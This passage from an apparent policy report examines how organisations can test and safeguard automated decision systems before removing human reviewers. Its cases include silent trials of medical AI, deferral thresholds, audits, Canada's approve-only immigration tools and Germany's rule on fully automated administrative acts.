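The first step is to rewrite the system's intended purpose. "Helps trained nurses rank patients" might become "ranks adults who enter their own symptoms at a touchscreen", and the hospital then has to test whether patients can do that. The hospital should also delete every safeguard that depended on the nurse from the old hazard analysis. If the analysis relied on a nurse to repeat implausible blood pressure readings, the hazard of a false reading now has no safeguard.

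The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian government agencies, has officials rate a system's "inherent risk" before they count any new controls. They may assume that existing standard controls stay in place, so an agency that plans to remove its reviewers should not count human review among those controls. Officials who are uncertain or disagree must choose the higher rating. This is sensible because Caetano and colleagues learned from risk and compliance staff that many organisations have tacit incentives to under-report risk.

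The guidance also suggests acceptance criteria, specific and verifiable conditions for treating a harm as adequately controlled. A hospital might require that its kiosk rank fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients dangerously low. The hospital should set this limit before it sees any results, because managers who have already paid for the kiosk will be tempted to accept whatever rate it achieves.

### Silent trials

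In a silent trial, an organisation runs a system on real cases as they arrive and records the outputs without showing them to staff. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such trials in pathology, and cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. It explains that a silent trial can reveal failures that do not show up in old data, such as the system failing to identify the right patients, a scan being unavailable when the software needs it, or a result arriving too late to use.

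Accuracy also often falls when a system moves from old records to new ones. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92 on old notes but 0.72 in a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes. The F1 score combines the share of true events found with the share of flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect system. For past side effects, the score in the silent trial was 0.79. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to changes in patients, note templates and the way doctors write.

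Sometimes a drop in accuracy has a more specific cause. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its most useful predictor had been the lack of a recorded reason for the appointment. Staff gave no reason for 13% to 15% of appointments in 2015–2019, but later for only 5% or 6%.

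A silent trial can also support automation. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested EAGLE, which predicts from a microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation that affects the choice of treatment. Very low scores counted as negative and very high ones as positive, while samples in between went to the usual rapid laboratory test. The researchers chose the cut-offs on earlier samples, then ran the system for four months on 197 new ones. The strictest cut-offs would have avoided 18% of rapid tests, with 97.1% of negative results correct, and the loosest would have avoided 43%, with 96.3% correct. Historically, 95.4% of negative results from the rapid test alone had been correct. Other organisations could also send uncertain cases to a better source of evidence instead of to a person, where such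 a source exists.

A silent trial must use the same kind of inputs as the planned deployment. If nurses keep entering the symptoms, the hospital will not learn how patients use the touchscreen, so patients should use the kiosk while a nurse separately decides their place in the queue. Even then, the trial will not show how patients behave once the kiosk's score decides their place. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* therefore places a pilot between the silent trial and full deployment. During the pilot, a person approves the system's actions, the system has limited permissions, and staff have already tested a fallback.

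### Comparing people, people with the system, and the system alone

An organisation can turn a silent trial into a three-way comparison by showing the output to staff in a randomly chosen half of the cases and recording it in all of them. Experts then establish the correct answer for each case without knowing where the proposed answers came from. The cases with hidden output show how well people do alone, the other cases show how well they do with the system, and the recorded outputs show how well the system does alone on the same cases. This works only where experts can establish the right answer whatever the staff decided. They can't always do so in bail decisions, as in Dane County, so the result for the system alone may be only a range.

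Few organisations run such tests. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies of medical AI, found almost no prospective evaluation of semi-autonomous systems. Gallifant and colleagues came fairly close. They tested their system alone and also had 17 research staff grade side effects in 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. Staff graded all six current side effects correctly in 19.4% of assessments without help and in 25.9% with it.

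Agreement among the staff rose much more than accuracy did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Gallifant and colleagues warn that staff may have anchored on the system's suggestions, in which case some of them were now making the same mistakes. Because the main results for the system alone came from different notes, the study does not show whether the staff improved on its output.

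Researchers who compare a system directly with people should count severe errors separately. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, readers who did not know the source rated 24% of AI reports on heart artery images unacceptable, compared with 12% of reports by the human operators. The AI was not significantly more likely to invent findings. Nearly all of its unacceptable reports missed a serious narrowing in an important section of artery, so a reviewer who checked only those sections might prevent most of the harm.

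Results for subgroups can also change what an organisation should automate. On the same scale as the appointment model, EAGLE scored 0.90 on samples from the original tumour but 0.75 on samples from where the cancer had spread, so Campanella and colleagues proposed using it only on samples from the original tumour. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, a later test at another cancer centre, measured 0.83 across both kinds of sample and found differences related to patients' ancestry. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the original trial would need to check its own results by group.

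### Unusual, incomplete and manipulated inputs

Ordinary cases may contain few of the inputs that cause the worst failures, so testers have to create those inputs. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes such a test for a diagnostic system. The researchers reran each patient's assessment five times without the patient's account of the illness, and five more times with normal results in place of those that had confirmed the disease. They then checked whether the system's confidence changed with the evidence. A system that stays just as confident after losing the main evidence for its diagnosis cannot be relied on to hand incomplete cases to a person.

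The hospital could test its kiosk in the same way by deleting the answer about heart medication, entering two contradictory ages, or describing a patient outside its intended purpose. If the kiosk gives a confident score anyway, the hospital can change the software or add a rule that sends such patients to a nurse.

People are more likely to manipulate a system once its output takes effect automatically. A patient with a sprained wrist may report "crushing chest pain" after learning that those words lead straight to the front of the queue. A nurse would probably have doubted the claim. The silent trial would not reveal this problem, because patients gain nothing by manipulating a score that nobody uses. The hospital should therefore ask staff to try to get the system to give them the wrong place in the queue, and record how easily they succeed.

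### The 3/n bound

Suppose that severe errors occur independently, with probability p in each case. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore roughly

p = 3/n.

After 300 cases without a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. A hospital needs about 30,000 such cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

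Small tests can look much more reassuring than they are. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of software that inspects factory surfaces, the system sent 237 of 270 test images to a person and classified the other 33 correctly. But the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the images it classified itself went down to 89.4%, so it could still be wrong on more than one in ten of them in use.

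A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate of severe errors is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000 cases. With one error, the hospital would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. The hospital should decide in advance whether an error ends the test or extends it, because a test that continues until the result looks good no longer gives 95% confidence.

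The bound applies separately to each subgroup. If 5% of patients need an interpreter, 30,000 cases include only 1,500 of them, and finding no severe errors in those cases shows only that the severe error rate for this group is below about 1 in 500.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The southern benefits office had a one-in-ten chance each year of getting all its self-employed claims wrong. In nine years out of ten it would process 100,000 claims without an error, and the formula would give an error rate below 1 in 33,000, although the long-run rate was 1 in 100. All the claims in a year depend on the same tax forms, so for this hazard each year counts as one observation. The office would need about 30 clean years to show that the fault occurs less than once a decade. It would learn much more by testing the software on altered forms.

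Milder forms of this problem are common, such as when one patient appears several times or one clinic supplies most of the images. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Each percentage comes from 8,580 ratings, but these include repeated ratings of the same cases, so there were fewer than 8,580 independent cases.

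An update weakens the assurance further, because a new version may fail on cases that the old one got right. The hospital can sometimes avoid starting its tests again by running both versions on stored cases and examining those where the output has changed, as long as nobody used the stored cases to develop the new version. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) applies a similar idea to clinical trials, reusing data from earlier trials where the outputs of the old and new models agree. But tests on stored cases cannot show how the new version handles later changes in patients or forms.

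### Setting a deferral threshold

The benefits office made fewer errors when its officers reviewed only doubtful claims, but it still has to decide which claims are doubtful enough to review. If its software gives a confidence score for each output, the office can automate the claims that score above a threshold and send the rest to officers. The invented figures below describe the office's original software, which gets 4,000 of 100,000 claims wrong.

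| Lowest confidence automated | Share automated | Wrong automated decisions | Error rate among automated claims | Error rate among the claims each row adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 180 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 80% | 680 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 1,100 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 80% | 90% | 1,600 | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| No threshold | 100% | 4,000 | 4% | 24% |

A manager who wanted an error rate below 2% might choose the 80% threshold. But one in eight of the last 4,000 claims that this threshold adds is wrong. The average error rate doesn't show this, just as it didn't show the problem with the chest X-ray software.

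The last column is a better guide. Rearranging the break-even condition shows that review reduces errors wherever the software's error rate is above q/(q + d). With the officers' catch rate (d) of 40% and false override rate (q) of 1%, that is 2.4%, which suggests the 95% threshold. The officers then review 20,000 claims, and about 2,840 decisions are wrong, compared with 3,116 at the 80% threshold and 3,360 with full review. Raising the threshold to 99% would double their work and prevent about five more errors. An office that gave severe errors extra weight might still think this worthwhile.

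This calculation assumes that officers perform as well on deferred claims as on others, but they may not. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians who were told a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. The office should therefore measure the catch rate on deferred claims while showing officers the same on-screen message they will see in practice.

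Recent studies show that when a system defers some cases to people, its errors can be concentrated in those cases. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* tested software that judges from eye scans whether a retinal disease is active. The software deferred 89 of 412 examinations, and those 89 contained 36 of its 61 errors. On the other 323, it was 92.3% accurate but missed about one in six active cases. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), a system diagnosed each of 551 simulated patients five times, and the researchers measured how consistent its answers were. It was 98.9% accurate on the 49.4% of cases with the most consistent answers. That is about three errors in 272 cases, a small enough sample that the true error rate could be nearly 3%.

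Deferral can also apply to decision rules instead of individual scores. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines software for allocating donated kidneys. The software originally resolved 20,181 kidney allocations. Under a hypothetical policy based on an audit of its rules, 17,471 of these (86.6%) could still be made automatically. This figure measures how much an organisation could automate, but does not show whether patients would do better.

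The share of cases automated also depends on which patients are examined. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, reports an average of 42.3% but a range of 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies covered general screening and others covered groups with more disease. A vendor's figure may therefore not hold for a hospital's own patients.

### When confidence is badly calibrated

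The software in the table is well calibrated, meaning that its decisions with a stated confidence of about 97% are right about 97% of the time. Suppose another program reports at least 99% confidence on the same 60,000 claims but is right on only 95% of them. An office that trusted the stated figure would expect at most 600 wrong automated decisions but would get 3,000.

The office can correct this by measuring the actual error rate at each confidence level and setting the threshold accordingly, provided that claims with higher confidence are still right more often than claims with lower confidence. If errors are just as common at high confidence as at low confidence, neither changing the threshold nor relabelling the scale will separate the right claims from the wrong ones.

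*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the second problem. The researchers asked eight freely available AI models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. On scans from people treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold gave any model an error rate of 5% or less, even when the researchers searched for one after seeing the answers. With a 10% limit, one model could have automated 24.4% of the images and the others at most 2.5%. The models were fairly small, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest ones available now.

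The choice of test cases mattered as much as the confidence scores. On scans from healthy volunteers, one model met a 20% error limit without deferring any of them, because it almost never reported a tumour. The same model found only about 4% of the abnormalities in the patients. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues warn that a threshold tested only on healthy people would look safest for the models that miss the most tumours.

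Signals other than stated confidence are also available. Zhang and colleagues found that consistency across repeated runs separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the model's own probability did, scoring 0.86 against 0.75 on the scale used for EAGLE. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied software that outlines structures in images. Sending 10% of the output for review cut errors by 43.2% with one combination of uncertainty measure and deferral rule, but by 14.7% with another. An organisation should compare several signals before it concludes that deferral does not work.

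A system's confidence can be well calibrated on average but wrong for a particular group. *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that deferral can then harm patients with under-represented conditions, because the system confidently decides cases it should have passed to a human.

### Official requirements in Australia and Canada

Australian agencies must begin an impact assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. They have until 30 April 2027 to apply the policy to existing uses they have not yet assessed. The policy covers several kinds of system, including those whose outputs could significantly affect the public "without human review". Removing the reviewer can therefore bring a system into scope, although one that materially influences administrative decisions is covered even with a reviewer.

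Australian officials rate several kinds of risk, and the highest rating becomes the rating for the whole system. If any risk is medium or higher, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* gives them a choice of doing a full assessment, changing the scope or function to bring the risk down to low, or abandoning the plan. Canada's questionnaire adds up points instead, so one serious danger can count for less than several minor ones. When unsure, Australian officials must choose the higher rating, whereas Canada favours the lowest-scoring option.

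Canada has stricter rules on independent review than Australia, where a second official approves the assessment and consulting outside experts is optional. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one qualified expert to review systems at Levels II and III before launch, and at least two independent reports at Level IV. Level I systems, such as the employment insurance model, need no peer review. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers check the department's answers to the questionnaire and its evidence of testing, but do not necessarily reproduce the results.

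Canada and Australia both expect officials to revise an assessment when a system's functionality changes, and Australia also expects a revision when data sources or user groups change. Removing a reviewer should count as a change in functionality, but an explicit rule would be safer because a manager may see it as a staffing decision. Canadian peer reviews must state their date and the model version, so readers can tell whether a review covers the current software. Neither country's guidance sets a minimum number of test cases. The Australian guidance recommends "a very high level of accuracy" for high-stakes decisions without giving a figure.

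### Whether the tests cost more than the review

An organisation could spend more on these tests than it would save by removing its reviewers. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that prospective trials are expensive, and recommends silent trials and estimates from past records as earlier steps. These steps help rule out bad systems cheaply, but they do not reduce the number of cases needed to show that severe errors are rare.

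Whether the test is worthwhile often depends on the number of claims. Suppose officers at the benefits office spend five minutes on each of 100,000 claims a year, or about 8,300 hours in total. If experts need 15 minutes to establish the right answer for a claim, checking 30,000 claims takes 7,500 hours. Automating 80% of claims saves about 6,700 hours a year, so the office would recover the time spent on the test in a little over a year, unless it had to repeat most of the test after updates. An office with 2,000 claims a year would need 15 years to collect the cases alone. It could pool results with other offices that use the same version for similar claimants, and run a short silent trial of its own to check that the software works there.

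The cost of testing also depends on the required error rate, which should be based partly on how well the current arrangement works. If officers now let a severe error through in 1 of every 1,000 claims, about 3,000 test cases without a severe error are enough to show that the software is no worse. Requiring 30,000 would hold the software to a standard that the officers do not meet. But an office that handles 100,000 claims a year might still want the stricter standard, because a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 claims would harm 100 people a year.

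For rare and serious decisions, no budget would be large enough to gather the cases needed for testing. Louisiana's parole board held 714 hearings in two years, and at that pace would need 84 years to hear 30,000 cases.

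## Safeguards for decisions made without human review

Even a system that passes every test will make some errors once nobody reviews its output. A reviewer does several jobs, often without noticing. An organisation that removes the reviewer has to arrange for each job separately or accept that nobody will do it.

| What the reviewer did | Possible replacement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped wrong refusals before they took effect | Let the system approve but not refuse | Everyone else waits longer or faces stricter checks |
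| Learned facts missing from the data | Notice, reasons and human reconsideration on request | People do not reply, or the second reviewer sees the same file |
| Held a case back when unsure | A delay before irreversible effects | Nobody uses the time, or waiting is itself harmful |
| Noticed repeated faults | Random audits and monitoring for drift | The sample is too small, or nobody acts on the results |
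| Stopped relying on a faulty system | Stop rules and a fallback service | No trained staff are left to take over |
| Answered for the result | A named official and a party liable for harm | The official cannot stop the system, or the injured person never learns of the error |

Delays, early notice and limits on outcomes can prevent harm in an individual case. The other safeguards mostly limit how long a fault lasts and how many people it affects.

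### Canada's work permit tool

In September 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using automated tools on applications from people already in the country who wanted to extend a work permit or work after graduating. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (2023) describes the process. The tools sort applications by complexity, using rules that officers wrote. If an application is routine, the tools can record that the applicant is eligible for the permit. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, on grounds such as security and health, and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applications by hand and may still approve them.

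The tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The finding of eligibility is automatic, but an officer still has to review the file, so the permit decision is not fully automated. The federal directive required less than this for the tools, which were at Level II. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, also cites a section of the immigration act that lets automated systems make decisions. The ban on automated refusals therefore appears to be departmental policy, which a later minister could change.

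IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two schemes in which software gives some applicants final approval, one for electronic travel authorisations and one for emergency travel from Ukraine. The department never had to complete an impact assessment for the travel authorisation system because that system is older than the requirement.

Approve-only rules protect applicants from being refused under a rule that does not fit their case. A worker who is wrongly refused may lose a job, and must then apply again within 90 days or ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Under approve-only rules, if the tool fails to recognise a good application, the only immediate result is that an officer looks at it.

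Wrong approvals are still possible, and the officer may miss them because the tool has already determined eligibility. They can also be hard to undo. The Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* describes 800 study permits that people obtained between 2018 and 2023 with false documents or statements. Of those people, 501 later applied to stay longer as students, workers or visitors, and IRCC approved 351 of them. These cases did not involve the work permit tool, but a wrong approval by any route can help someone obtain the next one.

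### Slower and stricter treatment of everyone else

In its impact assessment, IRCC reasoned that the tools cause no negative impacts because they only approve applications. This overlooks the applicants the tools do not approve.

Since April 2021, IRCC has used a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner sponsors them for permanent residence. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), applications that the tool passed took 7.7 months on average, and the rest took 9.5. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual assessment, and they waited twice as long for a final decision. The auditors accepted that such cases may be more complex, so part of the gap might have existed without the tool. The department had not examined this, and it had not carried out its plan to monitor whether waiting times fell for everybody.

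Annual targets made the problem worse. Officers finalise a fixed number of permanent residence applications each year, so every routine case they finish early uses up one of that year's places. A quick approval for one person can therefore delay someone else's, even though the software has refused nobody.

The department could prevent this by spending the time saved on applications that need manual assessment. Suppose a tool saves 20 minutes on each of 6,000 routine applications a month, or 2,000 hours in total. If 4,000 other applications need manual assessment, officers would have an extra half-hour for each. If the department cut the hours instead, officers would have no extra time for those applications.

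Officers may also judge applicants whom a tool has found eligible differently from the rest. Data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry examined a related tool for young people's work permits. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises their concern that officers might check admissibility less strictly once the tool has found someone eligible. In its response, IRCC also recognised that officers might refuse the remaining applicants more often than before.

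IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and it leaves the sorting rules out of their manual. But officers who use the original work permit tools receive a spreadsheet with each application's sorting result, so they know which ones the tool passed. Training may not be enough, because warnings about a biased AI had little effect on recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. As with insurers' approval-only systems, IRCC could test whether seeing the result affects officers' decisions by hiding it on a random selection of applications and comparing their refusal rate with that of the rest.

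### What a 1% audit can find

Suppose an office makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and 0.5% of them, or 500, are wrong. If staff recheck a random 1%, they examine 1,000 decisions and should find about 5 errors, leaving about 495 in place. A person who received a wrong decision has only a 1% chance of having it rechecked.

The five errors are still useful for estimating the total. Finding 5 in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%, or between 160 and 1,160 wrong decisions a year. The width of that interval depends almost entirely on how many decisions staff check. Checking a random 1,000 out of ten million decisions would estimate the error rate with nearly the same precision, but the share of affected people it protected would be one hundredth as large.

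Reviewing every case would correct far more errors than the audit would. Officers who caught 40% of errors would correct 200 of the 500, but if they also wrongly overrode 1% of correct decisions, they would introduce 995 new errors. The audit should introduce hardly any if a second person confirms each change.

An audit helps more people when the errors share a cause, because the office can then find and correct the rest. But an audit can miss faults that affect few people. If a fault affects 100 people, there is about a 37% chance that a 1% sample will include none of them.

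A simple random sample also reveals little about small groups. If 2,000 of the 100,000 people needed an interpreter, the audit would include about 20 of them. The office could instead check 500 decisions from that group and 500 from everyone else, then weight the results by group size.

Auditors must also be able to recognise errors. An auditor who sees only the original file will probably agree with a refusal based on a missing document, so some audits should include a call to the applicant. Auditors should also reach their own answer before they see the software's. IRCC's staff fully reassess a random sample of the young people's work permit applications twice a week, but this can reveal over-reliance on the tool only if they judge the applications themselves rather than follow the tool again.

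### Drift, stop rules and a fallback service

Drift is a change in the cases or data that makes a system less accurate than it was when the organisation tested it. Drift can also affect systems that use fixed rules, for example when employers start using a new form.

Audits detect drift slowly. If the office's error rate doubled to 1%, the yearly sample would contain about 10 errors instead of 5. If the office stopped the software whenever an audit found 10 or more errors, it would stop unchanged software in about 3% of years and miss a doubled error rate nearly half the time.

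Changes in the outputs are quicker to spot. If software that usually approves 60% of about 1,900 cases a week suddenly approves 70%, staff should find out whether the applicants have changed or the software has a fault. IRCC planned weekly statistics for the young people's work permit tool and could switch to monthly ones after three months of good results. Monthly figures suit gradual changes, but a sudden fault could affect a month's applicants before anyone looked.

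Some stop rules have to apply within a single case. The EDPS warns that a system may continue despite detecting high uncertainty, unless its designers have given it a way to halt or alert a person. For a benefits system, the EDPS suggests handing the case to a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. That rule would have sent many Robodebt cases to an officer.

Monitoring achieves little without the resources to follow up. The Auditor General of Canada reported that in 2023 and 2024, IRCC identified more than 153,000 students who might have breached their study permit conditions, but it had funding to investigate only 2,000 a year.

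Stopping a system also requires another way to decide its cases. An office that automates 80,000 claims a year and switches the software off for a month has about 6,700 claims to decide by hand. At five minutes each, this is about 560 hours, or a month's work for roughly four officers. If the office has dismissed those officers, its managers will be tempted to leave faulty software running.

Canada's directive did not require a continuity plan for the work permit tools because they were at Level II. If the tools failed, IRCC's officers could take over the routine applications, though more slowly, since they already assess the complex ones. A fully automated service has no staff already deciding cases, and any it keeps for emergencies will lose practice unless they regularly decide ordinary cases. Random audits are a good way to provide that practice.

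### Notice, reasons and delay

People can correct a wrong fact only if they know an organisation is relying on it. A useful notice therefore lists the main facts behind a decision, explains how software was used, and gives the person a way to reply before the decision takes effect.

IRCC published a general notice online when it launched the work permit tools, but it keeps their rules secret to prevent abuse. JURIST's *Canada dispatch* (2026) reports that two immigration lawyers, Will Tao and Karina Juma, believe applicants may be less able to respond to or challenge a decision if they are not told that automation was used in their case. Both concerns are reasonable, and the department could address much of each by showing applicants the facts it has recorded about them but not the thresholds in the rules. For example, an applicant could correct a wrong graduation date without learning how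 the rules use it.

Written reasons do not prove that a person considered the case. Another immigration lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. IRCC replied that AI makes no final decisions. The timestamp is weak evidence that nobody reviewed the case, since an officer could have read the file and then saved everything at once. A log of when the officer opened each document would be more informative.

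Notice protects people best when nothing irreversible happens until they have had time to respond. Eligible foreign workers in Canada may keep working while IRCC considers a renewal, so they do not immediately lose their jobs if the decision is slow. Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Maintained Status 365-Day Work Rule Now In Effect* (2026) reports that the department has extended the letter they use to prove this right from 180 days to 365. The department's listed processing time for work permits inside Canada was 227 days at the time, so the old letter could have expired more than six weeks before a decision.

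Delaying a decision does not help if the organisation treats silence as agreement, as happened under Robodebt. Delay is also unsuitable for emergency triage, where waiting itself harms patients.

### Who asks for reconsideration

Reconsideration helps only the people who ask for it. If all 500 of the office's errors were wrong refusals, and people appealed 12% of them and won 82% of those appeals, which are roughly the rates for Medicare Advantage denials, appeals would correct about 49 errors. That is ten times as many as the audit would find, but it would leave 451 people wrongly refused.

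Some people do not respond even when a government department contacts them directly. In 1,654 (53%) of the 3,105 investigations into students that IRCC completed, the student never replied to its request for information. In the rest, IRCC confirmed that 1,401 students were studying and only 50 were breaking the conditions. Students who had given up their courses had a reason not to answer, so the silent group probably included more breaches. But a system that penalised everyone who did not reply would also have penalised some students who were following the rules.

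Appeals also miss wrong approvals and decisions that people do not know about, so they cannot replace random audits, which include both.

Success also depends on whether the second decision-maker has more information than the system had. In Canada, a refused worker who applies again can add documents missing from the first application. The Federal Court is more independent but normally considers only the material the officer had. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that courts ask whether a decision was justified, transparent and intelligible, and whether the process was fair. A worker who wins in court usually gets a new decision from another officer, not a permit.

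A new application is therefore the better remedy when a fact was missing, and going to court is better when the process was unfair. A reconsideration without new evidence or an independent decision-maker will tend to repeat the first result. Appeals against England's calculated grades in 2020 had a similar limit.

### Named responsibility and liability

Caetano and colleagues describe three layers of control in a typical company: the business unit that makes decisions, a separate risk and compliance team, and internal auditors who report to the board. Auditors can ask an officer to explain a decision, but they may learn nothing from software that doesn't record the reasons for its decisions. An organisation that automates decisions therefore needs such records and an official who is accountable for the decisions.

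That official also needs the power to act. The reviewers of the young people's work permit tool wanted IRCC to identify who would audit the tool and respond to concerns. IRCC's revised plan made one of its branches responsible for proposing remedies to those who run the programme, but if the branch can only propose remedies, it cannot stop the tool.

According to the minister's briefing note, officers remain accountable for refusals. Responsibility for approvals is harder to assign, because an officer makes the final decision after the tool has determined eligibility. Unless IRCC specifies who is responsible for the tool's eligibility decisions, the officer may be blamed for a rule someone else wrote.

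Liability determines who pays for the harm, and the maker of the eye-screening system accepted much more liability than Doctronic did. Even full liability doesn't help an injured person who never learns of the error, so effective liability depends on notice and good records.

### Germany's rule on discretion

In Germany, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedures Act allows authorities to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026). An authority has discretion when it may choose between several lawful outcomes. It has a margin of appreciation when it may judge whether a vague legal condition applies, with only limited review by the courts.

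Few authorities have used the rule. The main examples are notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration, where the facts normally determine the result. An application that requires an official to balance competing interests would not qualify.

A related provision requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant information a person provides that the designers did not foresee and the automated procedure would not pick up. Under the separate tax code, an official takes over if a risk management system flags the return, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests this in a special section of the form. The general act does not give people a specific way to request that an official take over.

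Lack of discretion is an imperfect test of whether software can make a decision. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" may have only one correct answer in law, which courts can fully review, and still be too complex for an algorithm. The test also leaves decision support largely unrestricted, so an authority can give software a large role in a discretionary decision as long as an official signs it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may then stop exercising their discretion.

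Enforcement of section 35a depends partly on the people affected, because a decision that breaches it is usually unlawful but not void, so it generally stands unless someone challenges it in time.

Bavaria's 2022 digital law contains neither of the two conditions. Authorities there must regularly check that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer people non-digital advice and hearings. The absence of the two conditions gives authorities more freedom to automate, but makes protection depend on how well they carry out the checks.

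### Green's two-stage approval

Green, whose criticism of human oversight policies appeared earlier, proposes that agencies justify each important system in writing and then obtain democratic approval before using it. He does not conclude that they should simply remove the reviewers.

In the written report, the agency must first show that the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses outright, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide largely or entirely alone. He notes that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In other cases,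 people decide, and the agency may give them the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

An agency that plans to combine people with an algorithm also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then tests with the staff who would use the system, and then monitoring after launch.

Elected representatives or the public then review the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as they already do when they make regulations. After a failure, people would ask why the agency's leaders adopted the system, not just why an officer failed to catch its error.

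Approval under Green's proposal would be slow, and councillors may not be able to judge the technical evidence. An approval can also go out of date when the software changes, so agencies would need to seek approval again for significant updates. Delay harms people who are going without a service, such as diabetic patients who have no eye examinations. Green would require approval only for decisions above a certain level of stakes, which reduces these problems, but someone would still have to set that level.

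### A human decision in every serious matter

Requiring a person to make every serious decision would protect people who never appeal, before the harm occurs. In the office with 500 errors, an audit would find about 5 and appeals might correct 49, while officers who catch 40% of errors would correct 200. A person can also listen to an explanation and respond to it, which has value even when the outcome stays the same.

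Having officers review only refusals would avoid most of the 995 errors they would otherwise introduce, and would cut their work to a tenth. Suppose the software refuses 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants, and all 500 of its errors are among those refusals. The officers would still correct 200 errors and would wrongly approve only about 95 of the 9,500 people whom the software had correctly refused. This supports approve-only automation like Canada's, as long as wrong approvals do limited harm and applicants who need an officer do not wait much longer.

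Neither the German rule nor a general right to a human decision would reliably have stopped Robodebt. Calculating a debt involved no real discretion, so the scheme could have met the German rule's condition on discretion, although the need for a legal provision might have exposed that averaging had no basis in law. A human decision could have repeated the error, because human decision-makers had applied the same averaging rule in the manual programme of 2015. Green's proposal addresses the fault more directly, because the department would have had to publish evidence such as its own comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts.

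Louisiana's parole law is a harder case for the German approach because it leaves the parole board no discretion over prisoners rated above low risk. A similar German law could therefore permit automatic refusals on the wording of section 35a alone. Elected representatives also approved the statute, which is half of what Green wants. But Green's first stage would also require evidence that the score improves decisions and an assessment of whether parole needs discretion, whatever the statute allows.

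The later safeguards would not have helped much either. An audit of Louisiana's refusals could confirm that every rating followed from the prisoner's record, and an appeal could correct a wrong date of first arrest. But if Calvin Alexander's record was accurate, neither would have overturned the letter that cancelled his hearing.
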